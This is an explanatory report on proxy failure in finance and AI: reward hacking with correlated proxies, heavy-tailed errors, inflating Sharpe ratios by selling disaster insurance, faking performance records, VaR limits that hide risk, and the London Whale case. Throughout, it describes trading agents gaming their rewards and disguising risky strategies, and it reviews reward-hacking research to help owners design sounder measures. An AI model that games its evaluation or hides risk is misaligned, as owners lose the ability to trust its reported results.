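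| Bonus | k | Hours worked | Finding trades | Checking | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Weak | 0.75 | 9 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Strong | 0.2 | 10 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 3.7 |

With the weak bonus, the trader works an extra hour and still does most of the checking. With the strong bonus, the trader works longest but spends only about 23 minutes on checking. If the bonus did not make the trader work longer, the owner would do best to pay none.

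This depends on the two tasks competing for the trader's time. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) also describes the opposite case, complementarity, in which effort on one task makes the other easier. A trader who finds good trades by studying what could go wrong would be less likely to neglect the checks.

Wang and Huang apply the model to AI agents and conclude that any optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out. This nearly follows from their assumptions that effort is limited and that the evaluation partly drives the agent's behaviour. The model also fits hidden risk imperfectly, because selling puts takes no more effort than buying shares. Their argument about tools fits better. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs of tools that might interact, so an owner who tests its use of options and its borrowing separately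 may miss what it does with both.

### Why a correlated proxy can still fail

Owners usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with good results in the past. Suppose a firm has 100 accounts, of which 50 hold cash, 49 hold the index fund and one sells puts, each earning the profits shown in the earlier table. Across the accounts, the correlation between crash-free profit and average profit is 0.91. But an owner who picks the account with the highest crash-free profit gets the put seller, which has the lowest average profit.

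The correlation describes the existing accounts, 99 of which are harmless, but an agent that maximises the proxy ends up in the one case where the relationship is reversed. Choosing the trained agent with the highest proxy score can do the same damage as training an agent to maximise the proxy. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) observe in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that selection as well as optimisation can expose a mismatch between a proxy and its target.

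Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this idea. They start from a base policy, such as the way people normally drive or trade, and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They then prove a lower limit on what the owner gains, with gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

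true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

Here r is the correlation, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the base policy. In the example, the base policy is to pick one of the 100 accounts at random. Only 1% of accounts sell puts, so an agent that always sells them has a χ² of 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. Its proxy gain is 2.3 and its penalty is 4.1, which makes the bracket negative. The index fund's proxy gain is smaller, at 0.97, but its penalty is only 0.42. An agent that maximised the whole bracket would choose the index fund over the puts.

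Laidlaw and colleagues tested this approach in the traffic simulation, again with speed as the proxy and commuting time as the true objective. The base policy, which imitated human drivers, had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands). Agents trained on the proxy alone blocked the on-ramps and scored −57.38. When the researchers also penalised departures from the base policy, agents scored −1.15, about half as far below zero as the base policy. Agents trained directly on the true reward scored −0.93. These are medians of five runs. For the −1.15 result, the researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which an owner who cannot observe the true reward could not do.

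The penalty that worked compared both how often the agent and the base policy reached each situation and what they did there. This matters when small differences accumulate. A trader who buys slightly more each day than a trusted colleague can end the year with a far larger position.

More recently, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation between proxy and true reward. Their guarantee covers only situations that the trusted policy visits, and they leave rare or unseen situations as an open problem. For a trading agent, a crash may well be such a situation. The owner in the example also needs the true averages to work out that r is 0.91, and a crash-free record does not contain them. If the trusted traders sell puts, an agent that stays close to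 their behaviour keeps the risk.

### Errors with heavy tails

How much harm optimisation does also depends on how large the proxy's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value and light-tailed (very large errors are extremely rare, as in a bell curve), selecting for ever higher scores also selects for ever higher true value. If both follow bell curves of the same width, on average half of an outstanding score reflects true value.

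When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, an outstanding score probably comes from a large error. Suppose 10,000 strategies have true values that differ by a few points, and bad price data add 1,000 points to ten of them at random. Those ten take the top ten places, so picking the top scorer is no better, on average, than picking a strategy at random.

Heavy tails can also make a penalty for leaving the base policy ineffective. Developers of language models commonly base this penalty on KL divergence, which rises only slightly when departures are rare. An agent could copy the base policy 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise take an action that the proxy overvalues by a million points. This adds 1,000 points to its average score, although its behaviour has hardly changed and it may have achieved nothing more. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy-tailed errors in two reward models for language,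 whose scores looked light-tailed, but they warn that heavy tails are common elsewhere.

The errors described so far make optimisation useless but not harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the useless case weak and the harmful case strong. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. In one of its examples, the error tends to be large where the true value is small, and optimising the proxy drives the true value to its minimum. Surprisingly, the true value falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so the thickness of the tail alone does not determine whether a proxy is safe to optimise. The paper also describes a benign case with bell curves, in which the correlation between the proxy and the true value disappears among the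 highest scores but the true value keeps rising.

The put seller resembles the harmful example. Each additional put raises profit when there is no crash but lowers average profit, so the proxy's error grows along with the damage.

### Worst cases and ordinary practice

These theorems describe what could go wrong, which may differ from what usually happens. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they disagree only about policies that no agent is likely to find. They add that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and that as of 2022 developers had usually avoided the problem by taking some care.

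Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised imperfect proxies in a wide range of small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The environments were mostly grids and random decision problems with randomly generated rewards, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in trading. The fall was less severe for agents that planned only a short way ahead. Lengthening an agent's planning period without correcting its reward may therefore make the fall more severe.

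The objection is weaker for trading agents than for many others, because an agent could find put selling without an exhaustive search. The strategy is simple, many brokers offer it, and in the example it scores far higher than the index fund on the proxy.

One remedy is early stopping, which means ending the optimisation before it does harm. In the table, the owner would want to stop after the agent moves from cash to the index fund, but it is hard to know this from the proxy because it also rises at the next step. Karwowski and colleagues assume that the owner knows an upper limit on how much the proxy and the true reward differ, and they stop as soon as a further gain on the proxy could lower the true reward. They prove that this rule keeps the true reward from falling, but it can also rule out steps that would have helped the owner.

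An owner who chooses among finished agents can also stop early, by comparing fewer of them. If one account in 100 sells puts, a random group of five contains no put seller about 95% of the time, while a group of 500 almost certainly contains at least one. However, the best account that doesn't sell puts will usually be worse in a group of five than in a group of 500.

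## Risk-adjusted scores and how they can be inflated

A trading agent's owner can reward profit relative to risk instead of raw profit. The usual score for this is the Sharpe ratio, which the American economist William Sharpe developed in 1966 to judge mutual fund managers. It improves on raw profit in some cases. If two investments have bell-curve returns with the same average, the one with the higher Sharpe ratio is less likely to lose any given amount, so an agent limited to such investments has a reason to diversify.

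However, the Sharpe ratio does not limit the size of a bet. Borrowing to double a position doubles both the average excess return (the return above the safe rate) and the standard deviation, so their ratio stays the same. In the coin game with a 60% chance of heads, one round has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.2 whether the player stakes 1% of their wealth or all of it.

The ratio can also fall because an agent did unusually well. Excess returns of 1%, 1%, 1% and 9% over four years have a Sharpe ratio of 0.87. If the agent had given up everything above 2% in the last year, the ratio would have been 2.89. The agent can do better still by selling its chance of a very good year and keeping the cash.

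### The payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio

Goetzmann and colleagues worked out what an agent with no forecasting skill should hold to get the highest possible Sharpe ratio. These holdings depend on two probabilities for each outcome. The true probability, p, is how often the outcome happens. The risk-neutral probability, q, is today's market price of a contract that pays $1 only in that outcome, multiplied by one plus the safe rate. The values of q add up to 1 because buying one contract for every outcome guarantees a payment of $1.

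If investors did not mind risk, q would equal p. In practice, a dollar is worth more to most people in a crash than in a boom, so they pay more than the expected payout for a contract that pays in a crash, as they do for fire insurance. This makes q higher than p for crashes and lower than p for booms.

Let x be the agent's excess return in each outcome. Anyone can make x larger in one outcome by making it smaller in another, at market prices, as long as Σqx = 0. Since borrowing does not change the Sharpe ratio, we can fix the average excess return at some value m and look for the payoff with the smallest average square, Σpx². The standard method for a minimum under constraints (Lagrange multipliers, here λ and γ) gives one equation for each outcome:

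px − λp + γq = 0, so x = λ − γ(q/p)

Multiplying x by p and adding up over the outcomes gives m = λ − γ. Multiplying by q instead gives 0 = λ − γΣ(q²/p). Together these determine λ and γ, and the result is:

x = m + γ(1 − q/p), where γ = m / (Σq²/p − 1)

The variance of this payoff is γm, so the squared Sharpe ratio is m²/γm, or:

S² = Σq²/p − 1

The best payoff is therefore a straight-line function of q/p, and the agent loses most in the outcomes that other people pay most to insure against.

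A market with three possible outcomes (a crash, a flat period or a rise) shows the size of the effect. Here Σq²/p is 0.01/0.05 + 0.36/0.60 + 0.09/0.35 = 1.057, so the highest Sharpe ratio is √0.057, or 0.24. For an average excess return of 1%, γ is 17.5%. The last row of the table shows an index fund that has the same average return and can be bought at the same prices.

| | Crash | Flat | Rise |
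|---|---|---|---|
| True probability, p | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Risk-neutral probability, q | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| q/p | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio | −16.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Index fund | −14.1% | −0.6% | 5.9% |

The agent gains less than the index fund when the market rises and loses more when it crashes, in exchange for better results in the flat periods that make up most of the record. It doesn't need a view about the market to do this, and it doesn't need faulty data, since the calculation uses the true odds.

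The index fund's Sharpe ratio is 0.22, so the improvement to 0.24 is small. But if the record contains no crash and is otherwise typical, the index fund scores about 0.6 and the agent about 1.6. Most of the inflation an owner is likely to see comes from the missing crash.

An agent can get close to the highest possible Sharpe ratio by selling ordinary options. Goetzmann and colleagues consider an index with an expected return 10 percentage points above the safe rate and a volatility of 15%. Its annual Sharpe ratio is 0.631, and the highest possible is 0.748. An agent that sells one kind of call option (which gives its buyer the right to buy at a fixed price) reaches 0.731. An agent that sells one kind of call and one kind of put reaches 0.743. For each unit of the index, this second agent sells 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above the starting price and 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below it.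 Once the index falls past the lower strike, the portfolio loses $3.58 for every further dollar the index falls.

A longer reward window gives the agent more room to inflate the ratio. If the owner calculates the ratio from monthly returns, the best payoff raises it only from 0.192 to 0.194, but with annual returns the gain is nearly 19%. These figures assume an index that moves without sudden jumps. They are also true ratios, so they exclude any further inflation from a lucky record.

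The agent can also adjust its leverage according to its results so far. To maximise the ratio over the whole evaluation period, it should aim for a future average excess return of:

past average × (1 + 1/S_past²) / (1 + 1/S_best²)

S_past is the Sharpe ratio so far, and S_best is the highest one available from now on. If S_best is 0.6 and the agent has achieved 0.3, it should aim for 3.2 times its past average return, which takes a lot of leverage. If it has achieved 1.2, it should aim for less than half its past average. If its past average is negative, the formula no longer applies and the agent should borrow as much as it can, so an owner who wants less risk after losses will get more.

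Related scores have the same weakness. M-squared restates the Sharpe ratio as a percentage return, so the same payoff maximises both. The information ratio measures results against a benchmark instead of the safe rate, and an agent can maximise it by adding the benchmark to that payoff.

### Lo's simulated fund

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) showed how such a strategy would have looked to investors. He invented a fund, Capital Decimation Partners, and calculated its results from actual market prices between January 1992 and December 1999. Each month it sold put options on the S&P 500 that had strikes about 7% below the market and expired within three months. It started with $10 million, and the exchange's collateral rules determined how many puts it could sell.

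| 1992–1999 | Simulated fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The record includes the crisis of summer 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt. The fund lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September, or about 32% in all. It then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November and finished the year up 87.3%. The S&P 500 fell only about 14% over August and September and recovered quickly, so the record gives little evidence of how the fund would perform in a deeper or longer fall, even though an investor might have concluded that it had passed a severe test.

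An investor who saw the fund's positions would recognise the strategy at once, so Lo designed a second fund that hides it by holding only shares and cash. It buys more of a share as the price falls and sells as the price rises, in the amounts needed to reproduce the profits and losses of having sold a put option. In one of its 500 holdings, the fund goes from 5,850 shares to 33,013 within a week as the price drops from $40.25 to $36.50. To a casual reader, the manager seems to like buying at low prices. A ban on options would not stop an agent from learning the same trading pattern.

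An owner can also inflate the score by picking the best of many agents, even if no agent does anything unusual. Suppose 30 agents have no skill, so their true Sharpe ratios are zero, and their measured ratios over one year scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. By Lo's calculation, the best agent will show a ratio of 2.04 on average. A developer who trains 30 versions of a program and keeps the one with the best test result should expect something similar, although versions trained on the same data will differ less than independent agents would.

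### A score that resists uninformed trading

The four economists who derived the Sharpe-maximising payoff later designed a score to withstand this sort of gaming. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that gaming could have a substantial effect on popular measures even with high transaction costs. Their alternative resembles an average of the owner's satisfaction with each period's return:

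Θ = 1/[(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{(1/T) Σ[(1 + rₜ)/(1 + r_f)]^(1−ρ)}

T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each in years, rₜ is the return in period t and r_f is the safe rate for that period. The owner chooses ρ, and a higher ρ gives large losses more weight. The result, Θ, is a continuously compounded yearly rate. It is the guaranteed return above the safe rate that the owner would find as good as the actual record. As ρ approaches 1, Θ becomes average log growth, the quantity that Kelly's bettor maximises.

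This score is hard for an agent to game. Suppose the owner picks ρ so that an investor with no special information would do best by holding the index. Then no small trade at market prices can raise that investor's expected score, and because the score is concave, no larger trade can either. An agent can therefore raise its expected score only if it knows something that prices don't already reflect. Adjusting leverage in response to past results doesn't help, because each period enters the sum separately and earlier results don't change which trade is best next.

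This protection depends on market prices fitting the chosen ρ. If puts are more expensive than ρ implies, selling some will raise the expected score even for an agent that knows nothing. The owner may accept this, since by their own standard the agent is well paid for the risk, but they have to choose ρ carefully.

The running example, which earns 0.05% on an ordinary day and loses 60% on one day in 1,000, shows how the score behaves. Take ρ = 3 and a safe rate of zero:

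| Daily returns used | Θ | Guaranteed one-year result of equal value |
|---|---|---|
| 250 days without a crash | 12.3% | Gain of 13% |
| 250 days with one crash | −248% | Loss of 92% |
| True odds, one crash in 1,000 days | −53% | Loss of 41% |

When calculated with the true odds, the score gives a clear warning, and the penalty for an actual crash is enormous. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* also finds that the measure penalises tail risk. In a calm year, though, the average returns add up to 12.5%, and the score deducts only about 0.2 percentage points for risk, because it can penalise only the losses in the record.

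### How an unskilled manager can copy any record

Foster and Young, whose options-selling manager appeared earlier, turned that example into a general theorem. Choose any series of yearly growth factors x₁, x₂, …, x_T, each at least 1, measured relative to a benchmark such as government bonds. A factor of 1.10 means a result 10% better than the benchmark. A manager with no skill can reproduce the whole series with a probability of at least:

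1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

The proof builds the strategy one year at a time. Ignoring interest, the fund starts the year with w dollars and aims to multiply them by a factor x. The manager finds an event, such as a sharp fall in an index, for which a contract that pays $1 if the event occurs costs v = 1 − 1/x dollars. For a 10% target, x is 1.1 and v is about 9 cents.

The manager sells wx of these contracts and keeps the proceeds in the fund. The sale brings in wx × (1 − 1/x) = wx − w, so the fund holds wx dollars, enough to pay every buyer. As in the earlier example, the fund keeps the gain if the event does not happen and loses everything if it does.

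Sellers of insurance at market prices normally receive at least the expected payout, so the probability of the event is no more than v. The fund's probability of surviving the year is therefore at least 1 − v = 1/x. Multiplying these yearly probabilities gives the theorem. For ten years at 10%, the result is the 39% chance calculated earlier.

To copy a skilled rival's returns, the manager needs to know only what they were, not how the rival earned them. The odds depend on the total return relative to the benchmark, however it was spread across the years. Returns of 12%, 3% and 8% above the benchmark compound to a factor of 1.246, so the manager has at least an 80% chance of faking them. The chance of copying a rival who doubled clients' money relative to the benchmark is at least 50%, whether it took two years or twenty.

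If prices are exactly fair, an unskilled manager also cannot do better than this. The fund's expected value relative to the benchmark stays at its starting level, so the chance of multiplying it by 2.59, equivalent to beating the benchmark by 10% a year for ten years, cannot exceed 1/2.59, or about 39%. A spectacular record is therefore some evidence of skill, and a later statistical test builds on this, but few managers have records good enough to rule out a fake.

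### Bonuses, deferral and clawback

The theorem undermines several common ways of improving bonus contracts. A high-water mark pays a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. The unskilled manager can meet this condition every year until the fund collapses by keeping everything except the options in government bonds, because the fund never falls before then.

Deferring the bonus does more, but less than one might expect. Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund in which the manager fakes 10% a year on top of a 5% bond yield. The manager takes a management fee of 2% of the fund each year, but gets a 20% bonus on the excess return only after ten years. If the fund survives, it will be worth $352 million and the bonus will be $43.3 million. Their working paper calls this the expected bonus, but its formula gives the bonus paid if the fund survives. Allowing for the 61% chance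 of collapse, the average bonus is about $17 million. Management fees add $24 million on average, bringing the total to about $41 million. This is close to what the manager could expect with yearly bonuses, even though the manager's work adds nothing on average.

Clawback would not change this calculation, because the manager of a collapsed fund never received the deferred bonus and so would have only the management fees to return.

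Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund also fails to deter faking if they care only about average returns, because at fair prices their stake has the same expected value under the faked strategy as in bonds. A manager who fears losing that stake would behave differently, but might spread the risk over a family of funds that sell insurance against unrelated events. An ordinary reinforcement learning program is trained to maximize average reward, with no penalty for risk.

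Penalties seem more promising, since a manager who ruins the fund would then lose something. Let G be the total growth factor a skilled manager can deliver, φ the payment for delivering it, and δ a deposit that the manager forfeits after a collapse. A skilled manager could instead invest δ privately and gain δ(G − 1), so they will sign only if φ is greater than that. The unskilled manager receives φ with a probability of 1/G and otherwise loses δ. On average they come out ahead if:

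φ/G > δ(1 − 1/G), which simplifies to φ > δ(G − 1)

Any contract that pays enough to attract the skilled manager also attracts an unskilled one who doesn't mind risk, because both require the same minimum payment. With a $10 million deposit and ten years at 10%, the skilled manager wants more than $15.9 million. At exactly $15.9 million, the unskilled manager has a 39% chance of receiving the payment and a 61% chance of losing $10 million, and so breaks even on average.

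A penalty may still improve the behaviour of existing managers, even if it can't keep unskilled ones out. *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* finds that option-like fees can lead managers to ignore the risk of sudden price falls, especially if they will stay only a few years. It recommends that regulators consider negative fees after very poor results.

Penalties are easier to impose on a program than on a person, because a program has no private money to invest and no other job to take. The owner can make the penalty for ruin as large as they like, but a program trained only on calm years would never encounter it.

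Foster and Young (2010) conclude in *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on returns alone. They argue that deferral and clawback will leave room for gaming unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. A list of positions may not be enough, judging by Lo's second fund, where the danger lay in how the fund would trade as prices changed.

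### Why both results can be true

A manipulation-proof measure can exist even though no pay scheme can screen out the unskilled, a contrast that Foster and Young point out. The measure's guarantee applies to the expected score, averaged over all possible outcomes, while the theorem is about a single record of limited length.

The manager who fakes 10% for ten years illustrates both. If the fund survives, it returns 10% every year, so Θ is ln(1.1), or 9.5%, for any value of ρ. A skilled manager with the same returns gets the same score, and no formula that uses only returns could distinguish the two. If the faking manager's fund collapses, Θ with ρ = 3 is minus infinity. The expected score is therefore also minus infinity, which is correct, yet about 39% of such managers end the decade with an excellent score.

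The running example is less extreme. The average of Θ over many separate years is about −50%, close to its value with the true odds, so the score is nearly unbiased. But 78% of the years contain no crash, and in those years Θ is misleadingly positive, at around 12%.

A longer record improves estimates of rare events only slowly. Lo calculates that an owner would need 475 years of data to estimate, with a standard error of one percentage point, the probability of an event that happens in 5% of years. Daily data do not shorten this period much if the events are that rare.

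The measure works better in simulation, where an owner can include crashes at a realistic rate and run as many years as needed. There the expected score can steer training away from insurance selling that doesn't pay. The theorem applies to the live record, on which bonuses and the choice of managers usually depend.

### Contracts that discourage gambling

*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) offers a more hopeful answer. In its model, investors learn about a manager's skill from her returns and invest more with her when they think she is skilled. She can secretly make trades that add nothing on average but change how skilled she appears. These trades can have any pattern of gains and losses. In a simplified version of the model, she chooses to sell disaster insurance and adds random noise to the premiums so that investors cannot work out what she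 is doing.

A manager is most tempted to gamble when she is impatient, when her skill would earn large profits for the risk taken, and when she could apply it to a much bigger fund, because a temporary boost to her reputation is then worth more to her. In the model, managers who looked very promising and then disappointed are especially likely to gamble. A high-water mark does not encourage gambling if results don't affect the size of the fund, but it generally fails to prevent gambling once investors move their money towards good performers.

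Makarov and Plantin propose a contract that defers the manager's pay and uses her cumulative performance to determine when she receives it. Pay is deferred because gambling can mislead investors for a while, but its effect on their beliefs fades as true skill becomes clear. The promised payment also changes over time so that it is always at least as good as what she could get elsewhere. Otherwise, she might leave or demand new terms before her true skill became clear. Within the model, this contract eliminates the incentive to gamble.

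This is consistent with Foster and Young, who ask whether a contract can keep unskilled managers out and show that a finite record is not enough. Makarov and Plantin ask how to stop a manager from gambling when she might otherwise use whatever skill she has, and they allow time for evidence to build up. Their result supports deferring pay in principle, but not a fixed delay for everyone. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp find that moderate deferral requirements for bank managers reliably improve risk management only if the managers have good enough alternatives elsewhere. Otherwise, the effect depends on how quickly information about the risks arrives. They also find that strict requirements make risk management worse.

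A program cannot leave for another employer, and its designer can make it patient by raising the discount factor. The incentive created by capital flows is harder to remove. A firm might run several trading agents and shift capital each month to the one with the best recent score. If the agents' reward depends on how much money they control, the others then have the same reason to gamble as an impatient manager. The firm would also be moving capital towards whichever agent had sold the most insurance without yet having to pay out.

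## Risk limits that can be met while risk grows

Even a good score can reward an agent for selling insurance until the insurance has to pay out, so most owners also limit the risk an agent may take. But a risk limit, like a reward, depends on a measurement. An agent that earns more by taking more risk will usually go up to the limit, and its profit then depends on how much it earns per unit of measured risk. Suppose two trades each earn $250 a day, but one uses only a seventh as much of the limit. The agent can hold seven times as much of that trade within the same limit and earn $1,750 a day. A profit reward favours that trade whether it is safer or the measure leaves out most of its risk.

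### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and funds have long used value at risk (VaR) to set limits on trading. Let L be the loss over one day, with gains counted as negative losses. At a confidence level α, such as 99%, the definition is:

VaR_α = the smallest number ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

In other words, the loss will be no more than ℓ with a probability of at least 99%. The size of the losses in the remaining 1% has no effect on the figure. Expected shortfall (ES) includes them by averaging VaR over every confidence level from α upwards:

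ES_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, for u from α to 1

At 97.5%, this is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

In the running example, the account earns 0.05% on an average ordinary day, with a standard deviation of 0.2%, and loses 60% on one day in 1,000. Crashes make up 0.1% of all days, so the worst 1% of days also includes the worst 0.9% or so of ordinary ones. The cut-off is an ordinary loss, 2.37 standard deviations below the average:

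99% VaR = 2.37 × 0.2% − 0.05% ≈ 0.42%

That is about $2,100 on a $500,000 account. The figure would be the same whether the crash cost 10% of the account or all of it.

For the 97.5% expected shortfall, the worst 2.5% of days consists of the crashes and another 2.4% of days with ordinary losses, which average about 0.42%:

97.5% ES = (0.1 × 60% + 2.4 × 0.42%) / 2.5 ≈ 2.8%

This comes to $14,000, most of it from the crash. But the owner doesn't know the true odds and has to estimate both figures from a record.

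| Data used | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
|---|---|---|
| True odds | 0.42% | 2.8% |
| A typical year without a crash | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| A typical year with one crash | 0.45% | 10% |

Suppose the owner caps VaR at $15,000 and the agent can borrow at no cost. The agent can then take a position seven times the size of the account, and a crash would cost $2.1 million, more than four times the owner's money. If the owner instead capped expected shortfall at $15,000 and knew the true odds, the position could be only about 7% larger than the account. But if the owner estimated expected shortfall from a calm year's data, that cap would also allow a position seven times the size of the account.

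Expected shortfall is therefore a better measure of risk, but it doesn't correct under-sampling. The same is true when developers use it as a training objective.

Expected shortfall can also stay the same while the worst possible loss grows. A 60% loss once in 1,000 days adds as much to the average as a 600% loss once in 10,000 days, which is possible with borrowed money. An agent at its limit could exchange the first risk for the second, and the record would then be even less likely to contain the loss.

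### A careful trader under a VaR limit

A VaR limit can make the worst losses larger even if the trader is cautious and knows the odds. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001), a theoretical article, models investors who maximise a utility function, a score for how much they value each level of wealth. In the model, investors under a VaR limit often choose more exposure to risky assets than investors without one, and lose more when losses occur.

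An invented market shows how risk can grow while a trader meets a risk limit. A trader with $500,000 wants to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The coming year has three possible outcomes, and for each one the trader can buy or sell contracts that pay $1 if it occurs. The risk-free interest rate is zero. Without a risk limit, the trader does best by arranging to end the year with $500,000 × p/q in each outcome, where p is the outcome's probability and q is the price of its contract. The owner then requires a 99% probability that the loss is no more than 10%.

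| | Crash | Slump | Ordinary year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Price of a $1 contract, q | $0.02 | $0.30 | $0.68 |
| Result with no limit | −50% | −37% | +18% |
| Result with a VaR limit | −55% | −10% | +6% |
| Result with a limit on the cost of insuring losses | −29% | −10% | +5% |

To meet the VaR limit, the trader has to protect the account in a slump, which is fairly common, but not in a crash, which has a probability of only 1%. Reducing the slump loss to 10% costs $40,000. The trader pays for this by accepting less in the other two outcomes, so meeting the limit increases the loss in a crash from $250,000 to about $275,000.

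Basak and Shapiro propose a limit based on the expected size of the loss instead of its probability. The last row of the table applies a version of this idea, a cap on the market price of insuring the account against every loss beyond 10%. For the trader under the VaR limit, that insurance would cost about $4,500. With a cap of $2,000, the best choice loses 29% in a crash and gives up less than one percentage point of profit in an ordinary year.

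The result depends on the market. In some later models, a manager under a VaR limit is more cautious when prices can jump suddenly. Basak and Shapiro find that investors with VaR limits make a falling stock market more volatile. Bourlès and Deroïan (2025) model financial institutions that own shares in one another and manage their risk to a target probability of default. Closer links lead them to take more risk, which raises their expected return and their expected shortfall.

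### When two safe positions fail together

Adding up VaR across several positions can also give a misleading total. Suppose a position earns $100 on 99.3% of days and loses $10,000 on the other 0.7%. Its 99% VaR is −$100, a gain, because the loss occurs on fewer than 1% of days. If the owner holds two such positions with independent losses, the chance that at least one loses money on a given day is 1 − 0.993², or about 1.4%, so the pair's 99% VaR is $9,900. The pair might therefore exceed a VaR limit even though each position alone would pass almost any limit.

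The mathematicians Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath made this objection in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). They argued that a sound measure should be subadditive, which means that the risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

Value at risk (VaR) can be higher for a whole firm than the sum of the VaRs of its parts, so a firm could reduce its measured risk by splitting itself in two without selling anything. An owner who gives each of ten agents its own VaR limit can have the same problem, because every agent can stay within its limit while their combined VaR exceeds the sum of the limits.

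VaR can also favour concentration. If the owner doubles one position instead of holding two independent ones, VaR is −$200, even though the owner could lose $20,000 on 0.7% of days. A trader under a VaR limit would therefore do better to put everything into one bet. Expected shortfall is subadditive and ranks the doubled position as riskier. At the 99% level, it is about $9,950 for the two independent positions and $13,940 for the doubled one.

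### The reform of bank capital rules

Since the 1990s, regulators have let banks use their own VaR models to help determine how much capital they need for trading losses. In May 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall because VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its cut-off. The committee adopted the change in 2016 as part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB) and revised the standard in 2019.

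Under the new standard, a bank that uses its own models calculates expected shortfall at 97.5% instead of VaR at 99%. If results follow a bell curve, the two are almost the same, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. Expected shortfall is higher than VaR when extreme losses are more common than a bell curve implies. Banks must also base the estimate on a period of severe stress, so a few calm years cannot make a portfolio look safe. The estimate may still leave out a kind of crisis that hasn't happened before. Banks must also assume that some positions take longer to sell than others. Supervisors still compare actual losses with VaR to test the models.

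The reform remains incomplete in 2026. US regulators have proposed rules without a deadline, which makes it harder for banks' risk teams to get resources for the work, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026). In June, the European Commission adopted temporary adjustments, to run for three years from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or member governments objected. The Standard's *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* describes this as a delay to see what the United States and Britain do. The adjustments include a multiplier that offsets the effect on banks whose capital requirements would otherwise rise (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years*).

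Wilkes (2026) reports in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission also wants permanent changes. In December, Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission would probably drop a rebate connected with the standardised approach. This approach calculates capital with a formula set by regulators instead of a bank's own model. Dealers wanted the calculation to give more credit for diversification across types of asset.

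Banks already under the new rules do not necessarily use expected shortfall to calculate their capital requirements either. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standardised approach, though both banks think their regulators might still follow softer American rules.

### The London Whale

A week after the Basel Committee proposed dropping VaR, JPMorgan disclosed a large trading loss in its Chief Investment Office, which had recently changed its VaR model. The office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller insures the buyer against a borrower's default. The seller collects regular premiums and may have to pay a large sum later, much as a put seller does. The bank described the portfolio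 as a hedge against losses elsewhere.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The portfolio's net size grew from about $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of the year, then tripled to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. At the end of 2011, the bank had told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a measure that regulators use to set capital requirements. Closing positions would have been expensive, so the traders tried to reduce this measure of risk by making the portfolio bigger. They sold large amounts of insurance on financially strong companies, partly to offset insurance they had bought and partly to pay for it with the premiums.

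The two sides of the portfolio did not offset each other as planned. The portfolio lost about $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March, according to the unit's figures at the time. On 23 March the head of the unit, Ina Drew, told the traders to stop trading. In April the press reported that other market participants had nicknamed one of them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because his positions were so large.

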